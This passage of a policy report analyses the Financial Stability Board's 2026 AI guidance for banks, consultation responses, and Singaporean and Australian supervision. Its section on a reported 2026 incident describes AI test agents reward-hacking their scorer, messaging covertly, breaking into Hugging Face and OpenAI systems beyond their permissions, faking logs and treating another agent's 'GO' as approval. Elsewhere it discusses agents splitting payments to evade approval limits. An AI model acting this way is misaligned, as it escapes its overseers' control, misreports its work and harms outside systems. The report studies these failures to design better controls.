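Supervisors are better placed than banks to do this, because they can collect information from many firms. But lists of suppliers would not be enough if models from different companies behave alike. Ross and colleagues propose testing populations of models for correlated behavior. A supervisor could, for example, give the agents of 20 banks the same invented news report and count how many sold. If 19 did, the supervisor would have found a danger that no bank could have found alone. Reducing that danger would be harder, since each bank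 has good reason to use the most capable model it can get.

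## Two incidents in 2026 and what the proposed limits would have covered

Experiments and simulated markets provide only indirect evidence of how well the FSB's proposed limits would work. Two incidents in the second half of 2026 provide evidence from real systems, although neither happened at a bank. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and used one of the exchange's own AI tools in the process. The theft came two weeks after the October guidance, so it cannot have influenced the text.

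### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each test, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents, each meant to work alone, without internet access. The agents that drove the incident ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

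Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers investigated the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models.

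Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead of giving up.

The two accounts of the motive differ slightly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, but it also describes agents that continued the attack after they had the correct flag because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so continuing the attack could not have improved their scores.

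In either account, this was reward hacking, and it was far more harmful than the supplier agent's "disputed" invoices. OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt, which erased the messages, and testing resumed. The agents soon set up a new message board. A security alert led OpenAI to the activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later, the day before comments on the June draft closed.

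The evidence on the agents' behavior is unusually detailed but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own network, so the only account of it is OpenAI's.

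### The Board's warning to the G20

The Board warned the G20 about cyber risk from the most capable models, and the press covered the warning on 1 September, six days after OpenAI and METR published their accounts. The June draft only partly helps banks with this risk, because the Board did not write it for those models.

Most of the draft's advice on agents concerns a firm's own agents. A bank in Hugging Face's position would face someone else's agents, and restricting its own would not keep them out. The bank would depend on ordinary security and on the cyber exercises in practice 11.

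A weekend attack would be one useful scenario. The agents began the main attack on Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. Banks may not have long to prepare, since OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

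### The theft from Binance

People, not agents, planned the theft from Binance. The FBI said North Korea was responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea rejects the accusation (The Korea Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack*, 2026).

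Binance published its account of the attack on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned what work he and his colleagues did. In September they invited a second engineer to interviews for a fake job and had him download an "assignment" that contained malicious code.

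On 20 October the hackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of two more employees. One was the wallet engineer from June. Nine days later they used his credentials to install software that sent cryptocurrency out of Binance's online wallets over four minutes.

In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance promised to cover all losses and said that about $3 billion of the assets had already been frozen. By 3 November it put the figure at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Few victims of payment fraud can block that much, but more than $3 billion had still not been frozen.

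Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element. The hackers otherwise relied on familiar methods such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials. "None of it required a model," he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks companies have paid too little attention to what hackers can do with the AI tools their victims already use. Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in how companies respond to fake interviews, but Binance's account supports him on this point.

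If he is right, the June draft's advice on agents could also have had only a limited effect. Better control of the tool would have removed one step from a campaign that lasted over four months. The hackers had already reached the wallet engineer once without the tool, and they might have done so again.

### Which of the draft's limits would have applied

The comparison below is this report's own analysis and does not come from METR, OpenAI or Binance. It treats OpenAI and Binance as if they had been following the June draft, although the draft is addressed to financial firms and does not apply to an AI developer such as OpenAI. It is also unclear whether Binance's tool was an agent as the Board uses the term.

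| Limit or control | OpenAI's agents | Binance's AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted contact with other systems and agents | In place, but the agents got around it | Might have kept the tool away from colleagues' computers |
| Least privilege | Partly in place, but the agents gained more access | Might have reduced what the hackers could do with the tool |
| Human approval for steps outside the task | Might have helped if separate software enforced it | Might have stopped unusual uses of the tool |
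| Human approval for large payments | Not relevant | Would not have applied, because the tool did not send the money |
| Audit trail | Useful afterward, though agents faked parts of some records | Might have exposed the misuse before the theft |
| AI monitoring | Would probably have given an earlier warning | Might have flagged unusual requests |
| Kill switch | OpenAI began stopping the tests eight days after the main attack started | Could have disabled the tool, but was too slow for a four-minute theft |

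Restrictions on an agent's contacts and permissions depend on the agent staying where the firm puts it, and OpenAI's agents did not. They could write to each other with only the permissions they needed to install software, according to Wijk and colleagues, and they later gained permissions that nobody had meant to give them. A bank relies on the same kind of barrier when it keeps an agent away from its payment system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

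Isolation still works well against ordinary threats. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterward, and this would probably have contained the file from the fake interview. OpenAI's agents also worked on isolated virtual computers. But unlike a malicious file, which can only do what its author prepared it to do, a capable agent can keep looking for another way out.

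A bank's invoice agent is much less likely to try to break into surrounding systems than OpenAI's agents were, because those agents had instructions to hack something, worked with reduced safeguards and used an exceptional amount of computing power on each task. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems more than 100-fold. That is the company's own measurement, and a hundredth of the original rate may still be too high for a bank with thousands of agents. Containment is useful, but it should not be a bank's only protection against a large loss caused by an agent.

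The Board may have underestimated the risks of testing. The hypothetical firms in its annexes keep agents away from money until testing is complete. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, and OpenAI had not switched on the protections it gives its customers. A bank that tries to provoke its agent into opening financial accounts should use copies of the accounts and keep its monitoring running.

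The July incident also shows why an agent should not judge for itself whether it has approval. One agent recognized that an action against Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorization and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but a bank could not count on its own agents to refuse. For the Board's rule on human approval to work, separate software has to block the action until a person consents through a channel that agents cannot write to.

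A safe way to give up might have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop, instead of trying riskier methods. A bank could apply the same idea without retraining. It could let its supplier agent return an invoice as "cannot complete" and not count this against the agent's score. Staff would need to check a sample of these invoices, because the agent could otherwise use the label to avoid difficult work.

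### Noticing in time

Monitoring can work even if an agent moves between systems, as long as the agent cannot reach the monitor. OpenAI had software that checks its models' written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on the July tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using the kinds of behavior it had found in this incident. A monitor developed without that knowledge might have raised the alert later.

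People could not have followed the agents unaided, because the messages and files arrived at an average of more than 550 an hour over five days. At the earlier rate of 30 checks an hour, the bank would have needed about 19 reviewers on duty day and night just to read them.

The agents looked for ways to fake, edit or delete the logs of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. This strengthens the case for separate logs that the agents cannot access.

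The hackers misused Binance's AI tool nine days before the theft, so an audit trail of the tool's activity could have given the exchange time to act, but only if something in it had looked unusual. The requests came from a real employee's computer, so giving the tool its own identifier would not have revealed the hackers. According to Muncaster, Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the company considered the old controls too weak.

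Employees can also provide early warning if they have a reason to speak up. Segal points out that someone who suspects a fake interview must admit to job hunting to report it. He has no information that this happened at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance not to punish such reports. At OpenAI, staff did see a warning sign, but the people in charge of the response did not learn how significant it was. The company has since clarified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

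Money left Binance at an average of more than $1.5 billion a minute, so thirty minutes would have been far too long. Only an automatic limit could have taken effect in time. The June draft's approval rule for large transactions covers payments by agents, but an exchange could apply it to all transfers from its wallets. The exchange would also need a cumulative limit, like the bank with the supplier agent.

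If Binance had limited transfers from its online wallets to $50 million an hour without separate approval, the hackers would have taken $50 million in those four minutes, less than 1% of what they stole. They would have needed more than five days to take the rest. A busy exchange might have to set the limit much higher to avoid delaying genuine withdrawals. The approval would also have to come from a system that the hackers could not alter with the stolen credentials, since Binance lists an "advanced transaction-authorisation method" among their techniques.

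## From the June draft to the October guidance

The FSB revised its guidance between these two incidents. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face only a day before comments closed, so most people who commented on agents probably did not know about it at the time. The clearest changes for agents are firmer advice on human approval and the removal of a clause that compared agents to employees.

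### Seven questions and 123 responses

The FSB asked the public seven questions, including whether they agreed with its account of AI's benefits and risks, whether the 12 practices were comprehensive and clear, and whether they were flexible enough for newer types of AI. Two questions were about the case studies and one was about the glossary. Agents were mentioned only in the question about balance, alongside generative AI, so anyone with views on agents had to include them in an answer to a broader question.

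The FSB published 123 responses and may have received more, because respondents could ask to keep theirs private. Respondents included large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and UBS, and small ones such as Friendship State Bank. Among the trade bodies, the Institute of International Finance responded, and the Bank Policy Institute sent a joint response with the Institute of International Bankers. Visa, Mastercard, Bloomberg, the Bank of Russia and two campaign groups, Finance Watch and Better Markets, also responded. Binance commented about three months before the theft. Seventeen people responded as individuals.

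Many of the other respondents are consultancies and technology companies. Some of them would gain business if the Board asked banks for more testing and better records, so they have an interest in recommending both. Counting responses for and against a proposal would be misleading, because a trade body that may speak for hundreds of firms would count the same as one individual.

### Where respondents agreed

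Respondents with different interests accepted the Board's list of risks. techUK, which represents British technology companies, called the coverage thorough, including the part on agents, and said it matched what its members were seeing in live use. It pointed out three gaps, including the role of insurance in managing AI risk. Better Markets found the list comprehensive for a single firm and praised the Board for recognizing that a firm can create risk by not adopting AI, for example by missing fraud that AI would have caught.

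The consultancy RGP broadly agreed too, but found the discussion of risks much thinner than that of benefits. Detailed case studies supported the benefits, while most risks were general bullet points that readers had to interpret for themselves.

RGP's criticism applies well to agents. The June draft's case study of the fraud-detection agent gives figures for build time, share of rules and the fall in losses, but the draft covers reward hacking only in a brief mention and a footnote. A bank could get a fair idea from it of what a successful agent looks like, but would have to imagine what a failing one does.

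The October guidance does include a case in which agents behaved badly. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. This case is more useful to a bank than a general warning about unauthorized actions because it suggests checking whether any of the bank's own agents has permission to delete files it only needs to read.

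### Flexible principles or controls that outsiders can check

Respondents disagreed more about how specific the guidance should be. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA 2026), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, wanted the Board to keep to principles and did not want the practices and case studies to become prescriptive rules.

That worry is reasonable, because a supervisor who examines a bank needs something to compare it with. In the case study on record-keeping, the FSB describes banks that "certify" their agents and associates this with "more mature organisations". An examiner could easily conclude that a bank without certification is immature and ask it to explain why it has none. The FSB also expects records on agents to develop as "industry norms and regulatory expectations mature", so it seems to assume that supervisors will eventually ask for some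 of them.

Principles without examples are hard to apply, especially for a small bank with no AI specialists. In the consultation, the Board asked whether its case studies offered "actionable insights". The easier an example is to copy, the more it will look like a rule, and careful wording can't fully prevent that.

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, made a narrower request. It broadly supported the practices and liked the Board's description of them as a menu, but thought some passages departed from this by naming particular tools or methods. One passage, under practice 11, listed specialist sources, including ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, and the lists of the top ten security problems in AI systems published by OWASP, a software security organization. Another suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". UK Finance found both the list and the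 suggestion useful but asked the Board to make clear that they were "illustrations rather than expected approaches".

Other respondents wanted the opposite. Stephen T, who responded as an individual, liked the structure of the 12 practices and the emphasis on proportionality, but proposed five additions for agents, each meant to "convert an aspiration into an examinable control". The first was tested deactivation for material or high-risk uses. The idea came from the Board's warning that people may find it difficult or impossible to override an agent's actions or repair the damage.

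The June draft lists kill switches among the forms of human oversight, but a bank could install one and never try it. Suppose staff stop the supplier agent as a drill when it has submitted 12 of the day's 30 payments. They would want to check how many more payments went out before it stopped, whether any sub-agents kept working, whether the agent's credentials still opened the payment system, and whether it repeated the first 12 payments when restarted. A drill like this takes an afternoon and gives an examiner a record of how many minutes the agent took to stop and what faults staff found.

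### Evidence for relying on an AI output

Andrew J Devin, another individual respondent, proposed that firms keep evidence for each important decision in which they rely on AI. Devin called this a "decision-level evidential proof condition". It would apply to decisions about matters such as credit, insurance claims, trading, legal compliance and the response to cyber attacks. Administrative support and incidental AI help would not carry the same burden. The amount of evidence would depend on the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of the use.

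The June draft calls for a lot of documentation, but most of it describes the system. A firm records the system's purpose, limitations and test results, and who is responsible for it. For generative AI and agents, the firm may also keep earlier versions of the instructions so it can restore them if a change makes the system worse. An agent's audit trail also includes the steps the agent took. A firm could have all of these records and still be unable to explain why a loan officer accepted a particular recommendation.

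Suppose an agent recommends refusing a loan to a garden center because its sales fell by half between June and December. The system's records show that the model passed its tests, and the audit trail shows which accounts the agent read. Evidence for relying on the recommendation might include a note that a bank officer had compared December's sales with those of the previous December, since most garden centers sell little in winter. If the officer could not write such a note, the bank would have found a weak decision before it reached the customer.

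A requirement like this would make rubber-stamping harder, but it would take up reviewers' time. The bank in the earlier example, with 100 referred actions an hour and two minutes per review, needed four reviewers, and an extra minute per review to write down the reason would raise that to five. The bigger danger is that reviewers would paste the same sentence into every file or have software write it for them. The Board contrasts meaningful oversight with "tick-the-box" compliance, and a poorly designed evidence rule would produce more box-ticking.

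The evidence also has to come from a source other than the agent. MSP Advisory wanted records that an outside examiner could use, and it did not accept a model's own account of its reasoning as proof. It noted that banks that test and monitor their systems with the same few models could all have the same gap in their controls.

Devin's proposal and GFMA's position are closer than they first seem. Under the proposal, a firm could meet the condition however it chose, as long as it could show afterward why it had relied on the AI. Devin did not want the Board to prescribe a technical design, supplier or type of control. This is a principle, but a supervisor could still check it in a sample of 20 decisions. Firms that want flexibility in their methods should find it easier to accept than a list of required tools, though they may still dislike the extra scrutiny.

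### Stronger oversight and triggers for approval

The October guidance keeps the 12 practices voluntary and leaves their subjects unchanged. DIGIT reports that the revisions added points on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. On agents, the main differences are these:

| Subject | June draft | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of human oversight | Depends on materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | More intensive oversight for higher-risk uses |
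| Human approval of an agent's actions | For high-risk actions, steps outside the agent's original scope and payments above a certain value | Clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
| Controls designed for staff | Firms adapt them and treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Removed |
| Differences between agents and people | No general warning in the list of steps for agents | Firms should recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" |

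The June draft already tied oversight to risk, so the first change is a matter of degree. It could still affect an agent like the one that files documents, because advice that singles out higher-risk uses draws attention to the agent's wide access rather than its minor task.

But "more intensive" could mean several things. As with dual authorization, a second person who repeats the first person's check adds little, so a bank would usually gain more from a different check.

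The second change is the move to risk-based triggers. In the June draft, triggers switched between forms of oversight when an agent's performance changed or a user asked. A performance trigger responds to errors that have already happened, so an agent with a perfect record would keep its freedom until its first serious mistake. A risk-based trigger depends on what the agent is about to do, so it can prevent that first mistake too.

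### How a risk-based trigger could work

A bank can work out a trigger by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it would probably prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *L* its amount, *u* the share of the money that the bank could not recover and *d* the chance that a reviewer would notice the problem. A review is worth its cost, *c*, if

*p* × *L* × *u* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose a review takes two minutes at $60 an hour, so *c* is $2, and reviewers notice 65% of wrong payments. The other figures in the table are also invented.

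| Payment | Chance it is wrong | Share the bank could not recover | Expected loss prevented by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 to a supplier of ten years | 0.01% | 20% | $0.16 |
| $500,000 to a supplier of ten years | 0.01% | 20% | $6.50 |
| $200 to an account added yesterday | 2% | 90% | $2.34 |
| $9,000 to an account added yesterday | 2% | 90% | $105 |

If the bank required approval for every payment above $10,000, a person would check both payments to the old supplier but neither payment to the new account. With the risk-based trigger, a person would skip the $12,000 payment and check both payments to the new account, including the one where a review is most useful.

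The bank will not know these probabilities precisely, but often it does not need to. Reviewing the $9,000 payment would still be worth $2 if the chance of an error were 0.04% instead of 2%. The $200 payment is a close call, so a wrong decision about whether to review it costs very little. The calculation is less helpful for harm that is hard to price, such as exposing a customer's medical bills. There, the bank would probably do better with a simple rule that a person must approve any message containing such data.

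The trigger also has to be something the payment system can check, such as an account's age or a payment's amount. The system cannot apply an instruction to ask for help with "anything unusual", and if the bank left that judgment to the agent, the agent would be deciding when it needed supervision.

A drawback of clear triggers is that criminals can learn them. A criminal who knew that the bank checked new accounts for 30 days could register one and wait until day 31. The bank can make this harder by having reviewers check a few randomly chosen payments, whatever their risk.

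### Agents as "synthetic employees"

The clause about employees was the last item in the June draft's list of steps for generative AI and agents. The FSB suggested that firms adapt their "human resources controls and processes" to agents as they use more of them, treating the agents as "synthetic employees", but it did not explain how.

Reuters later described the clause as a recommendation to treat AI as synthetic employees. The clause was a little narrower than that, because it applied only to agents and concerned only the controls that a firm uses for its staff.

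A bank has many such controls, and most have an obvious version for an agent. The table applies them to the agent that pays suppliers.

| Control for staff | Version for the supplier agent | How an agent differs from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before hiring | Tests with old invoices and simulated attacks | A new version of the model can change its behavior overnight |
| A personal login | Its own identifier | Many copies can work under one identifier at the same time |
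| Access that fits the job | Least privilege, with a new review whenever its task changes | It can misuse a permission thousands of times before anyone notices |
| A line manager | A named person in the accounts department who answers for it | The manager may not understand how it fails |
| Separation of duties | A different system checks its payments | Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake |
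| A leaving procedure | The bank cancels its credentials and deletes its notes | Copies, sub-agents and scheduled tasks may keep running |

### The case for staff-style controls

Banks have used these controls for decades and have the people and software to run them. When a clerk joins, changes jobs or leaves, the personnel system notifies other departments to grant or remove access. Many banks have no equivalent for software that an individual team set up.

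Suppose the manager who launched the supplier agent moves to another department. The agent keeps paying invoices, but nobody reads its alerts, and a year later nobody remembers why it has access to the register. If the personnel system listed the agent under that manager, the transfer would prompt the bank to name a successor, just as it would for a team of clerks. This benefit grows with the number of agents, because a department might remember who is responsible for three of them but not for 300.

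Some staff controls also suggest ideas that a software engineer might not think of. Many banks require employees in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks off, because a colleague who takes over may discover a fraud the employee was hiding. A bank could also suspend an agent for a week each year and let staff or a different system do its job. The bank might discover invoices that the agent had been marking as disputed, and it would find out whether anybody could still do the work.

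### The case against calling agents employees

Personnel controls rely partly on motives. A clerk who steals may lose their job, their reputation and perhaps their freedom, and most clerks would not steal anyway. A bank cannot count on such motives to restrain an agent, and threatening the supplier agent with dismissal would only add text to its instructions.

Experience with people is also a poor guide to the limits of an agent's competence. A clerk who has handled invoices well for three months can probably be trusted to deal with an unusual one, or at least to ask a colleague about it. An agent may process 1,500 ordinary invoices without a mistake and then follow an instruction that a criminal hid in the next one. A manager who sees the agent as an employee past probation may relax the checks too early.

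Calling an agent an employee could also blur responsibility. Managers often share blame with the employees who report to them, but an agent cannot take a share. The word might therefore let a manager blame the agent without making anyone else accountable. The clause did not fit well with the Board's position that people remain accountable.

There is also the practical objection that a personnel department knows how to handle references, contracts and complaints, but not how to test a language model or cancel the credentials that one program uses to reach another. If it became responsible for agents, the people with those skills might have less influence.

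On balance, the controls were worth keeping, but not the label. A firm can use most of them without it because the June draft covers them separately, including identifiers, least privilege, lists of who is responsible at each stage, and a retirement stage for dealing with leftover data and access. A firm might mainly lose the link between agents and changes in its human staff, which it can create by adding one field to its AI inventory.

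### The deletion and the warning that replaced it

The Board removed the clause in October, although UK Finance, a trade body, had asked only for a note that the idea was an illustration. According to Reuters, the Board instead advises firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they receive in unexpected ways.

The second half of this warning is more useful to a bank, which needs to know that an instruction may leave out something every clerk takes for granted. The bank does not have to wait for researchers to settle how closely a language model's reasoning resembles a person's.

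Suppose the bank requires approval for payments above $10,000 and tells the supplier agent to avoid delays. Approval takes an hour. When a $12,000 invoice arrives, the agent could split it into two payments of $6,000, neither of which needs approval. It would pay the right supplier the right amount on time, but defeat the purpose of the approval rule. A clerk would probably know this was forbidden without being told.

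People sometimes pursue targets in ways their employers claim not to have wanted, so they differ less from agents than the warning suggests. In 2016, US regulators fined Wells Fargo after its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission to meet sales goals. But those employees knew that customers had not agreed, and some could be expected to object or report it, which a bank should not rely on an agent to do.

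The new wording is safer than the clause it replaced but gives a firm less to do. "Treat agents as employees" led to a list of controls, though some fitted badly, whereas a firm can recognize that agents are different without changing anything. It could apply the warning by asking, for every goal it sets, how an agent could meet the goal without doing the job. The supplier agent, for example, could split payments or mark invoices as disputed. The bank could then test for each of these, and make the payment software add up all payments on the same invoice before applying the $10,000 limit.

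The warning matters for reviewers too. If reviewers ask whether a sensible colleague would have taken a step, they may approve it because the agent's explanation sounds like a colleague's. They can instead compare the result with the register or the original order, a check that does not depend on how the agent reasons.

### The Board's reasons for the changes

According to Reuters, the Board said it strengthened its advice on agents because of feedback on the June draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

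The third reason cannot have been new in October, because the June draft already had a separate list of agent risks. The Board seems to have changed its mind about how much space and force those risks deserved, which it had raised with the public when it asked about the balance between all AI and newer forms. The growing interest among firms is a good reason to act early, since a bank can more easily build approval triggers into a new agent than add them to one that hundreds of staff already depend on.

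The Board's three reasons do not include the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters mentions the attack separately, as one of a series of incidents that made policymakers worry about AI systems getting around safeguards, but does not attribute that link to the Board. The officials who revised the draft in August and September must have known about the attack, and a stronger call for human approval is a natural response to it. Still, the Board's stated reasons would be enough to explain the change, and most of the feedback must have been written too early to reflect the attack.

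### Which requests the Board met

The Board satisfied the requests for flexibility more clearly than the requests for controls that outsiders can check.

| Request | Respondent | Result in October |
|---|---|---|
| Present "synthetic employees" as an illustration | UK Finance | The Board removed the clause |
| Keep the guidance flexible | GFMA and UK Finance | Met, since the practices remain voluntary and adaptable |
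| Say more about risks in practice | RGP | Met in part, since the guidance includes the life insurer's tests |
| Require tested deactivation | Stephen T | Not among the reported changes |
| Keep evidence for each important decision | Devin | Additions on documentation, but no reported requirement of this kind |
| Address risks beyond the single firm | Better Markets | Not met in the 12 practices, which still describe what individual firms do |
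| Cover the role of insurance | techUK | Not a subject of any of the 12 practices |

The result for Devin's proposal is the least certain. The Board added points on documentation, some of which may help a firm reconstruct a decision. But in DIGIT's summary, practice 3 still concerns records of a firm's uses of AI, not evidence about a single loan or payment. A firm could follow that practice and still have no evidence to show the owner of the garden center.

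The risk-based triggers come closest to a compromise. Each firm chooses its own, which suits GFMA, but once a firm has written them down, an examiner can pick 50 payments and check whether the right ones went to a person. Tested deactivation would have worked the same way and been a modest addition for any bank that already has a kill switch.

The Board cannot fully meet GFMA's request. It can call its case studies illustrations, but each country's supervisors decide whether to turn them into requirements.

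## How Singapore, Australia and the United States handle the same agents

The FSB has no power over any bank, and national supervisors employ the examiners who check whether a bank's triggers work. The October guidance therefore matters only as far as national authorities and firms decide to use it. Singapore, Australia and the United States all issued documents on AI or models in finance during 2026, and these differ widely in how they treat agents.

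### How voluntary guidance can gain force

A national supervisor can copy the Board's 12 practices into its own rules or use them to interpret duties that banks already have. The law firm Linklaters thinks supervisors may do the second over time, for example with duties on operational and cyber resilience.

Suppose a bank lets its supplier agent use a clerk's login, and a fraud follows. The supervisor cannot punish the bank for ignoring the Board's guidance, but it can ask whether the bank managed its operational risk properly and point out that the Board recommends a separate identifier for each agent. The bank would then need a good reason for not giving the agent its own.

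Firms may also adopt the practices without any pressure. Freas, Werry and Simon, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, written for the law firm Skadden, expect the practices to influence supervisors and advise firms to compare their own governance with the practices. They suggest that a multinational firm could use the practices as a common baseline and add whatever each country requires. Both law firms sell compliance advice, so they have an interest in treating a voluntary document as important.

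But a precedent supports them. In 2011 US authorities issued guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the guidance led banks to spend heavily on regular validation, documentation and new organizational structures. Industry feedback suggested that it had come to be applied more prescriptively than the authorities intended, especially at small community banks.

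The 2011 guidance is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the authorities that issued it also examine banks. A bank that ignored it could expect its examiner to raise the matter within a year or so. The Board has no examiners, so its guidance probably needs a national supervisor to adopt it before it can have a similar effect.

### Singapore: guidelines that cover agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026, eight days before the Board published its guidance. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

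The guidelines are final but not yet in effect. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems (sections 3 and 4) from 7 October 2027. They should meet those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and the skills a firm needs (sections 5 and 6) by 7 October 2028.

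This order makes sense for a firm that must find out what AI it uses before it can control it. It suits agents less well, because the controls that would stop a bad payment are mostly life-cycle controls, which in the 2025 proposal included human oversight (Simmons & Simmons, *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2026). A bank that launched a payments agent today could run it for almost two years before MAS expected those controls, although Singapore's existing technology risk rules would apply in the meantime.

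None of the reported expectations requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. MAS wants firms to apply the guidelines in proportion to risk and lets them tailor their approach, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). A bank could therefore justify requiring human approval for large payments and only occasional checks for small ones.

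MAS is more definite on accountability. It expects the board and senior managers to oversee AI risks and assign clear responsibilities. A firm is also accountable for AI that another company developed or operates if the firm uses it in its services (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026)).

Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are not law. Under its general policy, breaching one is not a crime and carries no civil penalty, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. A bank would be unwise to treat them as optional, because MAS also licenses banks and can require them to hold more capital.

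In March 2026 MAS also published a toolkit for firms, which includes a handbook and case studies. It developed the toolkit with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. MAS intends to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, so it could issue more specific advice before the life-cycle expectations take effect.

### Which way the influence ran

Ho Hern Shin, a deputy head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the Board's work on AI. That makes MAS more likely to treat the Board's guidance as a reference, and also makes it harder to tell which of the two influenced the other.

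MAS published its proposal seven months before the FSB's June draft, which cites earlier publications by authorities in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada as examples of what authorities already emphasize. Freas and colleagues likewise describe the practices as distilled from what leading firms already do. If a future Singaporean rule resembles one of the 12 practices, the idea may have come from Singapore.

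A national document that adopted something new in the October guidance, such as the risk-based triggers, would be better evidence of the Board's influence. If MAS included such triggers in its 2027 proposals, the Board could reasonably claim some of the credit, although a supervisor could easily arrive at the idea independently.

### Australia: a warning under existing rules

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds. In late 2025 it examined how a group of large firms used AI, and on 30 April 2026 it wrote to all the firms it regulates about the weaknesses it had found. In the letter, APRA (2026) accepts that AI can improve productivity and that businesses that fail to adopt it may be at a disadvantage.

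The letter covers the use of agents, according to the law firm Ashurst. It created no new legal duties, so it did not add a requirement that a person approve an agent's actions. In its media release, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage" but expected a significant improvement. It identified a gap between how powerful firms' technology is and how well they can monitor and control it.

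That description fits agents well. A bank that could stop its supplier agent only by calling the software company would have such a gap, even if the agent had never made a mistake.

Lawyers disagree about how threatening the letter is. MinterEllison's *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management* warns that failure to respond "will inevitably lead to regulatory intervention or enforcement". Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, describe enforcement as reserved for firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. The milder reading is more convincing, because APRA chose to write a letter when it could have proposed a new standard.

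Even on that reading, the letter has some force. APRA's existing standards on operational risk and information security are binding, and once APRA has publicly described a weakness, it can expect firms to have looked for it. Nixon and colleagues call the letter APRA's first published expectations about AI for boards of directors and accountable executives. Australian law already requires banks to name senior people accountable for particular parts of the business, who must take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures. An executive who had read the letter and done nothing would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

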